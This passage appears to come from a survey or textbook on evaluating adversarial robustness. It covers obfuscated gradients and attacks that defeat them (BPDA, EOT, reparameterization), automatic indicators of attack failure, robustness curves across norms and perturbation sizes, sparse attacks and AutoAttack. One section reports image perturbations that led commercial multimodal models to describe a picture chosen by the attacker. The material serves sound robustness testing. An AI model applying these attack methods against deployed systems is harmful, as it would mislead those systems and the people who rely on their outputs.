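Some defenses mask the gradient by design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call such gradients obfuscated. They examined nine defenses from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

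| Defense | Problem with the gradient | What defeated it | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | differentiable stand-in | 0% |
| Input transformations | shattered, some also random | stand-in and averaging | 0% |
| Detector using distances to neighbouring inputs | shattered | high-confidence adversarial examples | 5% |
| Random removal of neurons | randomized | averaging | 0% |
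| Random resizing and padding | randomized | averaging | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing or exploding | differentiable stand-in | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing or exploding | differentiable stand-in | 55% |

The other two papers used forms of adversarial training, and their claims held. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031.

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because the defense contains a step with no useful slope. Suppose a defense rounds every colour value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A value of 0.52 becomes 0.5, and tiny changes to it still give 0.5. The rounding step therefore has a slope of zero, which makes the whole gradient zero by the chain rule. But an attacker with ε = 8/255 can raise the value to 0.551, which rounds to 0.6. The classifier then receives a change about three times as large as the one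 the attacker made.

Athalye and colleagues attack defenses that contain a step with no useful gradient by using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defense to get the prediction, but computes the gradient as if that step were a similar smooth function. For rounding or JPEG compression, this stand-in can be "output equals input", which has a slope of 1. The gradient is approximate, so the attack may need more iterations. The prediction must still come from the real defense, because when Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both the prediction and the gradient, their attacks became far weaker or failed.

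Thermometer encoding turns each colour value into a row of on/off digits, so that 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. Its developers reported 80% accuracy when they combined it with adversarial training. BPDA reduced that to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. The encoding had weakened the attack used to generate training examples, so the model learned from poor ones. The developers' own results contained a warning, because adversarial examples made on another model had cut accuracy to 67%, a larger drop than their white-box attack achieved.

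Randomized defenses change the image or the network on every run, which also changes the gradient. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random draws. Suppose a pixel's true average slope is 0.1 and the randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The gradient from a single draw has the right sign 63% of the time, and the average of ten draws has it 85% of the time. For a linear model with equal weights, a sign step would have 26% of its full effect with one draw and 71% with ten.

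The original test of the defense that removes random neurons used a single gradient step. An attack that took many steps, averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each, reduced accuracy to zero at ε = 0.031. The paper that introduced random resizing and padding reported 32.8% accuracy under its strongest attack, which used a small set of fixed patterns, and described an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Expectation over transformation (EOT) reduced that defense's accuracy to zero, even when an image counted as a success only if it fooled the model all ten times it was tried.

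Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defenses that run a long calculation on the image before classifying it. The chain rule multiplies the slopes of all the stages in the calculation. A hundred stages with a slope of 0.5 shrink the gradient by a factor of about 10³⁰, and a hundred with a slope of 2 enlarge it by as much. Attackers can avoid this problem through reparameterization, which restricts the search to images that the calculation leaves unchanged. If g is the calculation, the attacker finds a differentiable function h with g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z, and then searches over z, so the gradient no longer has to pass through g.

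Defense-GAN replaces each handwritten digit with the nearest image that a generator network can produce. Athalye and colleagues used reparameterization to search among the generator's own images, and found ones that were close to the original digits and fooled the classifier. A perfect version of the defense would return these images unchanged, so its robust accuracy would be zero. The actual version finds the nearest image only approximately, and its errors made this attack fail. Athalye and colleagues then attacked the actual version with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which succeeded on 45% of the digits.

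### When the stand-in itself misleads

A stand-in gradient helps only if it resembles the function it replaces. Its shape can matter a lot, as it does in spiking neural networks, which imitate the brain's signalling. A neuron in such a network outputs 1 when its internal voltage passes a threshold and 0 otherwise, so its slope is zero on both sides of the threshold. To train these networks, developers replace that slope with a surrogate gradient, a smooth bump centred on the threshold. A narrow bump matches the jump closely but is almost zero for most neurons, and widening it to reach more neurons makes the slopes less accurate.

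Testers have commonly reused the training bump in their attacks. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that this can give a false sense of security, and it uses several different bumps instead. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025, published at CVPR 2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues adjust the bump for every neuron, time step and image as the attack runs. The farther a neuron's voltage has typically been from the threshold, the wider its bump becomes. They combine this with a version of PGD that adapts its step size to each input value.

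On an adversarially trained spiking network for CIFAR-10, a standard adaptive PGD attack using the training bump had a success rate of 75.4%. A stronger attack raised it to 88.4%. On a network that uses a newer type of neuron, the parallel spiking neuron, the rate rose from 78.6% to 98.6%, so almost all of that network's apparent robustness had come from the poor gradient.

The correction is sometimes smaller. On recordings from an event camera, it was only 2.6 points for one training method. When the network encoded its input randomly, an older attack succeeded slightly more often than the new one (63.6% compared with 62.8%). Success rates were still rising slowly after 1,000 steps, so even the new figures probably overstate robustness.

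### When the numbers run out

Gradients can fail in ordinary models too, because computers store numbers with limited precision. Suppose a classifier with two labels scores the correct label higher than the other by a margin m. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and for large m the magnitude of its slope with respect to m is about e⁻ᵐ. This is 0.007 at m = 5 and 0.000000002 at m = 20. Once m exceeds about 17, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1 + e⁻ᵐ to exactly 1, and the computed loss is zero.

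A gradient-sign attack uses only the slope's sign, so a small slope alone doesn't stop it. The attack fails when rounding errors determine the sign or when the slope underflows, meaning it becomes too small to store and is recorded as zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the step leaves that pixel unchanged. If every slope is zero, taking more steps from the same image won't change it either.

An attack can stop working on a model that has not become more robust. Multiplying all the model's scores by ten doesn't change any predicted label, so the smallest input change that causes an error also stays the same. But it makes every margin ten times as large, and an attack that uses cross-entropy may then fail.

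*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) reports the problem in conventionally trained networks. In a small CIFAR-10 network, the gradient's average length was 2.07 for images on which FGSM succeeded and 0.034 for images on which it failed. The paper also reports that a black-box attack did more damage to this network than white-box FGSM.

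One repair divides the scores by a constant before computing the loss. The other lowers the loss for the second most likely label, and it generally worked better. Across eight networks at ε = 4/255, this second repair reduced accuracy under FGSM by 1 to 19 points. Under PGD it reduced accuracy by at most about 6 points, and by less than 1 point for most of the networks. For ordinary models, numerical failure therefore distorts one-step tests far more than PGD tests.

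### Indicators of attack failure

Most of these failures leave traces that a program can look for. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues built automatic checks for six of them in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021).

| Indicator | What triggers it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero, or computing it returns an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | the loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within 0.001 of the image | averaging |
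| Silent success | the last image in the search is not adversarial, but an earlier one was | return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimization | the last ten steps still bring at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | the image fools a substitute model but not the target | include the whole defense in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | the attack fails even with no limit on the change | a different loss |

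Before the attack, the tester checks for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on as few as ten images, because either problem makes a full run pointless. The tester does the next three checks after the attack. If the tester finds no problem in these and the attack still fails, the tester reruns it on a few images with no limit on how much it can change them.

Silent success is a programming error in which an attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that the model classifies correctly. Pintor and colleagues found this error in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries of the time: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks.

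They then retested seven defenses, most of which other researchers had already shown to be weaker than claimed, on 100 images each. The third column gives the lower of the two results from AutoAttack's two versions of PGD.

| Defense | Original test | AutoAttack's PGD | After repairs | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 0% | 1% | saturated scores left no usable gradient |
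| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 28% | 9% | noisy loss, silent success, unfinished search |
| Input transformations | 32% | 12% | 0% | randomness, silent success, unfinished search |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | only ten steps |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | 77% | 3% | 1% | steps shrank with the gradient |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 1% | attack ignored the compression |
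| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 3% | steps shrank with the gradient; search got stuck |

AutoAttack's PGD would have exposed the problem in four of the seven defenses without any diagnosis. It still greatly overestimated the robustness of the other three, which have a noisy, random or non-differentiable part. Both versions of the attack were necessary, because on defensive distillation one gave a robust accuracy of 99% and the other 0%.

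The indicators stayed inactive in two sound tests, one of an undefended network with no robust accuracy and one of an adversarially trained network with 48%. Two controls are too few to estimate how often false alarms occur. Pintor and colleagues also stress that inactive indicators do not prove robustness, because they cover only known failures. For k-winners-take-all, two indicators stayed active after the repairs, so the 9% robust accuracy may still be too high.

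### What the path of an attack shows

The indicators use the course of a search to detect failed attacks. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* tested whether it can also be used to measure robustness, using clothing images from Fashion-MNIST. The paper recorded 20-step PGD attacks on 3,000 correctly classified images for each of three copies of a small network: one trained normally, one trained against attacks at ε = 0.1, and one trained against attacks at ε = 0.2.

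Neither the loss nor the gradient's direction showed which network was most robust. The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 were 8% and 68%. The more robust of the two, trained at ε = 0.2, had the less stable gradient early in the attack. An unstable gradient therefore doesn't prove masking, but it is a reason to test further.

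The number of steps before the first error distinguished the networks better. The ordinary network misclassified most images at the first step. For the network trained at ε = 0.1, the first errors were spread over many steps, and the network trained at ε = 0.2 classified a large group of images correctly at all 20 steps.

The evidence about the loss curves is weaker than it looks, because the curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1. At that limit, the two networks had robust accuracies of 73.0% and 75.3%, so one would expect similar curves. The count of steps has the same problem. At ε = 0.1, about 85% of the correctly classified images on one network and 89% on the other stayed correctly classified under PGD, so the networks can't differ much in how many images withstand every step. The count is also close to robust accuracy by definition, since the test counts an image that never fails as robust.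 Like robust accuracy, it will overstate robustness if the gradient is masked.

### Results that a working attack cannot produce

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that an attack may have failed, each a result that contradicts a simple expectation. PGD can adjust its direction after each step, so it should do at least as well as FGSM. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so it should also do at least as well. A larger ε permits every change that a smaller one does, so it should never reduce success. If 100,000 random samples within ε include an adversarial example, a gradient attack should have found one too. And an attacker with no limit on the change can always succeed, so accuracy should fall to zero.

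The unlimited attack is a useful first check because it needs no new method. In the retests by Pintor and colleagues, it flagged five of the seven original evaluations, missing those of input transformations and JPEG compression.

A warning sign shows that the attack is deficient, but it does not always mean that the model masks its gradient. Before concluding that it does, the tester has to rule out simpler causes, such as the short PGD steps in Rajhans and Khawarev's tests or a curved loss that makes FGSM fail at a larger ε.

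Finding no sign of obfuscated gradients is weaker evidence than finding one. *MPD-SGR* (2025), which presents a defense for spiking networks, reports that black-box attacks did less damage than white-box attacks and suggests that the defense's robustness therefore does not come from obfuscated gradients. But a white-box attack with a poor surrogate gradient can outperform a black-box attack and still miss many adversarial examples.

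| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Many steps do worse than one | steps too short to reach ε, or a search stuck at a local optimum | check that steps × α covers the allowed region; vary α and the starting point |
| Accuracy under FGSM jumps during training | catastrophic overfitting | run PGD with at least ten steps every epoch, and AutoAttack on the final model |
| Black-box beats white-box | masked gradient, or a one-step white-box attack | run PGD; then look for rounding, randomness or saturated scores and apply the matching remedy |
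| Random search beats gradients | no useful gradient, as in decision trees | run Square Attack for longer; try a differentiable stand-in |
| An unlimited budget leaves accuracy above zero | flat loss or a search stuck in one region | change the loss; start from an image of another class |
| A larger ε does not raise success | curved loss under FGSM, steps too short, or masking | run PGD with α scaled to ε |
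| The gradient is zero or returns an error | underflow, or a step without a slope | compute the loss from raw scores or for the second most likely label; use BPDA |
| The same image gives a different gradient each time | randomness in the defense | average over more draws until accuracy stops falling |
| The loss is still rising at the last step | too few steps | double the number of steps and compare |
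| An earlier image fooled the model but the final one does not | the program returns the last image | keep the best image from the whole run |
| The attack fools an undefended copy but not the defended model | the attack ignores part of the defense | build an attack that includes every part |

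## Choosing the size and kind of perturbation

Even a properly working attack measures robustness only at the ε and norm the tester chose. Testers usually choose these by convention. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) checked 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences. Twelve gave results for a single ε, five for a few values, and five for a wide range. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, still ranks models at one ε per norm.

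### The robustness curve

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) instead proposed treating robustness as a function of ε. A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against ε. It starts at the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs and cannot rise as ε increases.

To draw the curve, a tester needs only the size of the smallest change that makes the model fail on each input. The table shows two invented models tested on the same five images, with all sizes in units of 1/255.

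| Model | Smallest change for each image | Robust at 3 | Robust at 8 | Robust at 12 | Robust at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 10, 10, 11 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 2, 4, 14, 18, 22 | 80% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

PGD and AutoAttack search within a fixed ε, so a tester who wants ten points on the curve has to run them ten times. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change to each image that causes an error, so a single run gives the whole curve.

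*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) builds such an attack by letting PGD's limit change during the search. For each image, it works as follows.

1. Compute the margin, which is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label, and its gradient. Dividing the margin by the size of the gradient gives a straight-line estimate of the distance to an error. Set ε so that the search can move that much farther.
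2. Take a gradient step that lowers the margin, and project the result back to within ε of the original image.
3. If the model now fails, record the change if it is the smallest so far, and reduce ε by a small percentage.
4. If the model is still right, raise ε. Before the first success, use a new straight-line estimate. After it, add a small percentage.
5. Repeat, shrinking both the percentage and the gradient step as the run goes on, and return the smallest successful change.

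Suppose the attack finds an adversarial example at 10/255 and sets the next limit 5% lower, at 9.5/255. If the search fails there, the attack raises the limit by 5%, to about 9.98/255. The image moves back and forth across the model's decision boundary in smaller and smaller swings, while also moving along the boundary toward a point closer to the original image.

As with any attack, the distances it finds may be too large, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one.

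### When two curves cross

In the table above, model A appears fully robust at ε = 8 and not at all robust at ε = 12, while model B stays at 60%. A developer free to choose ε could make either model look more robust than the other.

The same thing happens with real models. Risse and colleagues compared four ways of training a small CIFAR-10 network for robustness, and tested each with ℓ∞ attacks on the full test set. The table shows robust accuracy, calculated from their error rates.

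| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Margin regularization with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularization for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at a perturbation size of 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. All three sizes are within the range researchers commonly use for CIFAR-10.

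Testing at a few values of ε doesn't fully solve the problem. Risse and colleagues proved that for any two finite lists of ε values with no value in common, a data set and two classifiers exist such that the first classifier is more robust at every value on one list and less robust at every value on the other. The proof uses an artificial data set of points on a line, so it doesn't show that such reversals are common.

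Measured curves may also cross even when the true curves don't. If the attack works poorly on one of the models, that model's measured curve is too high.

Testing at a single ε can also favor models trained for that value. Risse and colleagues plotted the curves of two published models, one for MNIST and one for Fashion-MNIST, whose developers had trained them to resist changes of up to 0.1. Both curves changed slope at about 0.1, possibly because training had pushed the decision boundary only just past that limit. Such a model would score well in a test at 0.1, and only the curve would show that slightly larger changes could fool it.

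### Thirty models over a range of limits

Scionis and colleagues made the largest of these comparisons in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They attacked 30 published defenses, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, on 1,000 images each under ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. For each norm they combined several minimum-norm attacks and kept the smallest change found for each image. They chose the combinations using 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13. On those 13, at 12,000 queries, the combinations mostly came closer than AutoAttack to the lowest known curve.

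They then ran AutoAttack itself at ten values of ε to see how much the usual rankings depend on that choice. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defenses moved by at least five ranks across those values. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten defenses moved by at least two ranks.

Some of these moves reverse large differences in robustness. At the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5, model C19 has 71.1% robust accuracy and C9 has 58.9%, but at larger limits C9 is more robust than C19.

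Other rank changes probably mean much less. Six of the CIFAR-10 models lie between 64.2% and 67.3% at the same limit, so the lowest of them could climb five ranks by gaining about three points on the others. At the lowest values of ε, the ranking mostly reflects accuracy on unaltered images, and at the highest values every model is close to zero. The number of rank changes shows that a ranking at one ε is fragile, but not how many of the changes would matter to someone choosing a model.

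Reversals that appear only at large ε also seem to be rare under ℓ∞, the most common norm. Scionis and colleagues report just one ℓ∞ pair, the ImageNet models I1 and I3, that changes order only beyond the customary limit.

### One score for the whole curve

Since a curve doesn't give a ranking by itself, Scionis and colleagues summarize each one by the area under it. They call the resulting score the Defense Optimality Index.

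The area equals the average distance, because each of the n images adds a strip of height 1/n that runs from zero to that image's distance. It is 9.8 for model A above and 12 for model B.

The index divides this area by the area for a hypothetical best model, whose distance on each image is the largest that any model in the pool achieved. If the pool contains only A and B, those distances are 9, 9, 14, 18 and 22, which average 14.4. Model A therefore scores 68% and model B 83%.

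The scores depend on which models are in the pool. If we add a model C with distances of 24, 1, 1, 1 and 1, its one large distance raises the imaginary model's average to 17.4, even though C is a poor defense. The scores of A and B then fall to 56% and 69%, but their order stays the same because both areas are divided by the same number. Scionis and colleagues deal with this by publishing a fixed pool, so that later defenses can be scored against the same reference.

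The choice of attacks matters more because it can change how the defenses rank. The pool contains only white-box attacks that use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't faithfully test defenses with masked gradients or non-differentiable parts. Such a defense could rise in the ranking because the attacks failed.

Accuracy on unaltered images affects the area too. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that comparing models by area is unfair when their starting accuracy differs, since a curve that starts higher has more area under it even if it falls just as fast.

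The index also gives weight to large changes that a tester may not care about. Model B beats model A only because of three images with distances of 14 or more. If the area stops at ε = 8, model A averages 8 and model B averages 6, so model A ranks higher. With an area score, the tester doesn't have to choose a single ε but must still choose the largest ε to include. Scionis and colleagues use the point where the imaginary best model reaches zero.

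### What a test in one norm misses

A linear model shows why robustness in one norm is weak evidence of robustness in another. Risse and colleagues give the smallest change that alters a linear model's label as the model's score divided by a measure of its weights that depends on the norm. This measure is the sum of the weights' absolute values for ℓ∞, their Euclidean length for ℓ2, and the largest absolute weight for ℓ1.

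The table applies the formula to an image with a score of 0.5 and two models. One has 3,072 weights of size 0.01, like the linear model used earlier to explain FGSM. The other relies on a single colour value with a weight of 0.8. (The figures assume that every value has room to move.)

| Norm | Smallest change, equal weights | Smallest change, one weight | Customary CIFAR-10 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
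| ℓ1 | 50 | 0.625 | 12 |
| ℓ2 | 0.90 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.016 | 0.625 | 0.031 |

Of the three tests, the first model fails only under ℓ∞ and the second only under ℓ1. An ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change every input value a little, which does the most damage when many weights matter equally, whereas an ℓ1 limit lets the attacker put the entire change into the input value that matters most.

Scionis and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for six CIFAR-10 models. AutoAttack has no ℓ0 version, so the last column instead gives each model's rank by area score among the 20.

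| Model | Trained against | ℓ1 at 12 | ℓ2 at 0.5 | ℓ∞ at 8/255 | ℓ0 rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 9.1% | 64.2% | 66.5% | 13 |
| C10 | ℓ∞ | 5.3% | 65.7% | 57.6% | 19 |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% | 5 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% | 3 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% | 2 |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 0.2% | 7.4% | 0.0% | 1 |

C6 has the best area score of all 20 models under ℓ∞. Someone who saw only its 66.5% there would not guess that its accuracy falls to 9.1% under an ℓ1 attacker who can fully flip 12 of the 3,072 colour values, or change 24 of them halfway. The ℓ∞ and ℓ1 limits are conventions and don't represent equal effort by the attacker, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure how much worse the model is under ℓ1. But its true robust accuracy under ℓ1 is at most 9.1%, which is low even without the comparison.

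C10 and C11 can be compared more directly because they have the same architecture and come from the same paper. C10, trained against ℓ∞, is 13.5 points better than C11 under ℓ∞ but 37.8 points worse under ℓ1.

On ImageNet, a model's rank under one norm was a better guide to its rank under the others. Three of the ten models ranked near the top under all four norms, and the same five led under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2. But results under one norm were a much poorer guide to how robust a model was under another. Model I1's robustness was 45.2% under ℓ∞ at 4/255 but only 6.5% under ℓ2 at 3.0.

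### Why sparse attacks need their own methods

Testing under ℓ0, which counts the changed values, requires a different kind of attack. A gradient-sign step changes almost every colour value, so on CIFAR-10 a single step has an ℓ0 size of about 3,072.

Gradient descent can't reduce this count directly, because the count drops only when a change reaches exactly zero. Shrinking a change from 0.3 to 0.2 leaves the count the same, so the gradient there is zero. Trying every combination isn't feasible either, because there are about 2 × 10²⁸ ways to choose just ten of the 3,072 values. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

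*σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2025) replaces the count of changed input values with a smooth approximation. A change of size z contributes z²/(z² + 0.001) instead of 0 or 1, so a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. This function has a usable slope, so the attack can lower the approximate count and the model's margin together by gradient descent.

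The stand-in tends to leave many tiny nonzero changes, each of which still adds 1 to the true count. So after every step, the attack zeroes all changes below a threshold, which starts at 0.3. While the model misclassifies the image, the threshold rises and removes more changes. When the model classifies it correctly again, the threshold falls and the attack resumes searching for an error. In one example from the paper, the attack first changed 2,813 values in an image of a frog, which the model still labeled correctly, then found an adversarial example with 1,381 changed values and finally one with 52.

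The choice of sparse attack greatly affects the result, as the table shows for three attacks on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. FMN is the ℓ0 version of the minimum-norm attack described above. The Brendel & Bethge attack starts from an image of another class and moves along the decision boundary.

| Attack | Robust accuracy when 24 values may change | Median number of changed values | Seconds per image |
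|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 51.1% | 26 | 0.59 |
| Brendel & Bethge | 34.0% | 16 | 4.68 |
| σ-zero | 23.5% | 11 | 0.73 |

A tester who used only FMN would have reported more than twice the robust accuracy measured with σ-zero. σ-zero's margin over the best competing attack was smaller on some other models. On a model trained against ℓ1 attacks, σ-zero needed to change a median of 32 values, and the Brendel & Bethge attack needed to change 34. When Scionis and colleagues used their algorithm to divide 4,000 queries among three ℓ0 attacks, 3,200 went to σ-zero.

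### Perturbation size in tests of multimodal models

The choice of ε matters just as much for multimodal models, language models that also accept images. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured how often an altered image led a commercial model to describe a different picture chosen by the attacker. They used 100 pairs of images and averaged the results over GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They varied one setting at a time from defaults of ε = 16/255 under ℓ∞ and 300 iterations.

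| ε | Average success | Iterations | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4.0% | 50 | 29.0% |
| 8/255 | 28.3% | 100 | 48.7% |
| 16/255 | 60.0% | 300 | 60.0% |
| 32/255 | 80.0% | 500 | 62.3% |

These models look nearly immune when tested only at 4/255, but at 16/255 they fail more often than not. Doubling ε from 16/255 to 32/255 added 20 points, while increasing the iterations from 300 to 500 added 2.3, a difference that could be due to chance with 100 image pairs. Yuan and colleagues note that 32/255 is far above what researchers usually consider imperceptible.

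These results also depend on what counts as success. A judge model rated how similar the description of the altered image was to that of the chosen picture, and Yuan and colleagues counted ratings above 0.5 as successes. In their main test of GPT-5.4, with 1,000 pairs at ε = 16/255, lowering this threshold to 0.3 raised the success rate from 44.5% to 75.4%.

### The case for a fixed ε

Keeping a customary ε makes results from different laboratories comparable and stops developers from picking the value at which their own model looks best. A fixed limit also saves computation on weak models, because the attack can stop at the first adversarial example it finds, while a minimum-norm attack has to keep looking for a smaller change.

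Another reason is that large changes can alter what an image shows. A robustness test depends on the original label remaining correct, and beyond some ε it doesn't. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found this even at the customary 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They trained a model that kept 74% accuracy under AutoAttack and showed people the altered images that had fooled it. They estimated from the answers that about 10% of AutoAttack's images no longer fit their labels, which would limit human accuracy to about 90%. If so, the model's 74% is closer to human performance than it appears. However, the human study was small, and its images came from attacks on a highly robust model. Earlier research had found that such images are more likely to fool people.

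Demanding robustness at too large an ε may even do harm, because a model that learns to ignore every change within ε will also ignore changes that alter the true label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes images altered within a norm limit to change their true label, which 40 people then judged. On the images whose label had changed, models trained to resist ordinary adversarial examples tended to match the human labels less often than other models did.

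People can notice an alteration that is too small to change the label. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), viewers identified altered images more than half the time from ε = 4/255, and over 80% of the time at 8/255. The paper concludes that smaller changes are more dangerous when a human operator checks the inputs. For such a system, robustness to changes below 4/255 matters most, and a single test at 8/255 doesn't measure it.

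These are reasons to limit the range of ε, but not to test only one value. A curve over the range includes the customary value, so a tester can mark both that value, for comparison with other work, and the point where the labels stop being reliable.

The distance between images of different classes gives a first estimate of how large ε can be. Risse and colleagues found that the smallest such ℓ∞ distance was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and only 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. No classifier can be robust on both images in a pair once ε reaches half the distance between them, because the image midway between them is then within ε of both and can have only one label. This limit is about 34/255 for CIFAR-10 and about 9/255 for the traffic signs, which is barely above the customary 8/255.

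These figures are only upper limits, because an attack can create ambiguous images that no data set contains. The labels that Bartoldson and colleagues questioned had changed at 8/255, less than a quarter of the CIFAR-10 figure. To find the usable range, testers therefore need to ask people to label a sample of altered images at several values of ε. If people's answers start to differ from the original labels at 8/255, a tester should prefer model A from the first example despite model B's higher area score, because A's curve is never below B's up to that point.

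## Choosing how hard to attack

After choosing a norm and a range of ε, testers must decide how much computation to use on each image and how to use it. They can take more steps, restart the search from other points, target particular wrong labels, change the loss, or add a different attack. Some of these options lower the measured robust accuracy much more than others.

### Steps, restarts, target labels and losses

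More steps help an attack finish its search, with large gains at first that then fade. In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size, on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. APGD did poorly with 20 or fewer steps in total across restarts, and its performance levelled off only after about 500.

Restarts help when a search has settled in a poor local optimum. Targeting specific labels helps for a similar reason. An untargeted search tends to move toward whichever wrong label is closest at the start, which may be out of reach within ε even when another wrong label is reachable. A targeted run aims at one chosen label, but the tester still counts any wrong label as a success.

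The attack combinations in *Adversarial Frontiers* give indirect evidence of how much restarts and target labels help. Scionis and colleagues used an algorithm that divided 12,000 queries among attacks by repeatedly making the addition that brought the largest gain per query on 17 models. The table totals these additions.

| Norm | First runs | Restarts | Runs with a target label |
|---|---|---|---|
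| ℓ0 | 1,800 | 5,000 | 5,200 |
| ℓ1 | 2,700 | 9,300 | 0 |
| ℓ2 | 3,300 | 4,000 | 4,700 |
| ℓ∞ | 3,200 | 8,700 | 100 |

More than a third of the queries went to target labels under ℓ0 and ℓ2, and almost none did under ℓ1 and ℓ∞. Restarts took a large share partly because no single run could use more than 1,000 queries. But the algorithm often stopped runs before that cap. It stopped APGD's first runs under ℓ∞ at 700 queries, so restarting was more useful there than continuing for another 300.

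Changing the loss can find adversarial examples that more steps would miss. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct label, but the model makes an error only when a wrong label becomes more probable than the correct one. Liu and colleagues show two altered copies of one CIFAR-10 image, both within 8/255 of the original.

| | Correct label | Strongest wrong label | Cross-entropy | Result |
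|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | attack fails |
| Second copy | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | attack succeeds |

The first copy has the higher loss because the correct label's probability is lower, but the remaining probability is spread over nine wrong labels, and none is more probable than the correct one. Maximizing cross-entropy therefore favors this copy. On a ResNet-18, Liu and colleagues found 190 images on which PGD failed and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) succeeded. C&W reduces the margin between the correct label and the highest-scoring wrong label. PGD's versions of these images had higher cross-entropy than C&W's, by 0.105 on average.

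### Combining attacks

Different attacks fail on different images, so testers usually run several and count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. In this invented example, three attacks run on the same five images.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fooled | fooled | fooled | fooled |
| 2 | fooled | correct | correct | fooled |
| 3 | correct | fooled | correct | fooled |
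| 4 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 5 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 60% | 80% | **40%** |

The best single attack gives 60% accuracy, and the combination gives 40%. Averaging the three figures would give 67%, a worse estimate than using attack A alone. The tester has to store the result for every image because the three percentages don't show which images each attack fooled.

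A second attack helps only if it succeeds on images where the first one failed. When Liu and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-34, PGD succeeded on 56.55% of the images and C&W on 56.28%. Both succeeded on 54.71%, so together they reached 58.12%. PGD overlapped far more with APGD, which succeeded on nearly every image that PGD did, so adding PGD to APGD would have gained less than 0.03 percentage points.

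### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack applies this rule with four attacks in a fixed order.

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss.
2. APGD with a loss called the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR).
3. The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. It succeeds if that change is within ε.
4. Square Attack, which changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the model's scores.

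Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to fool.

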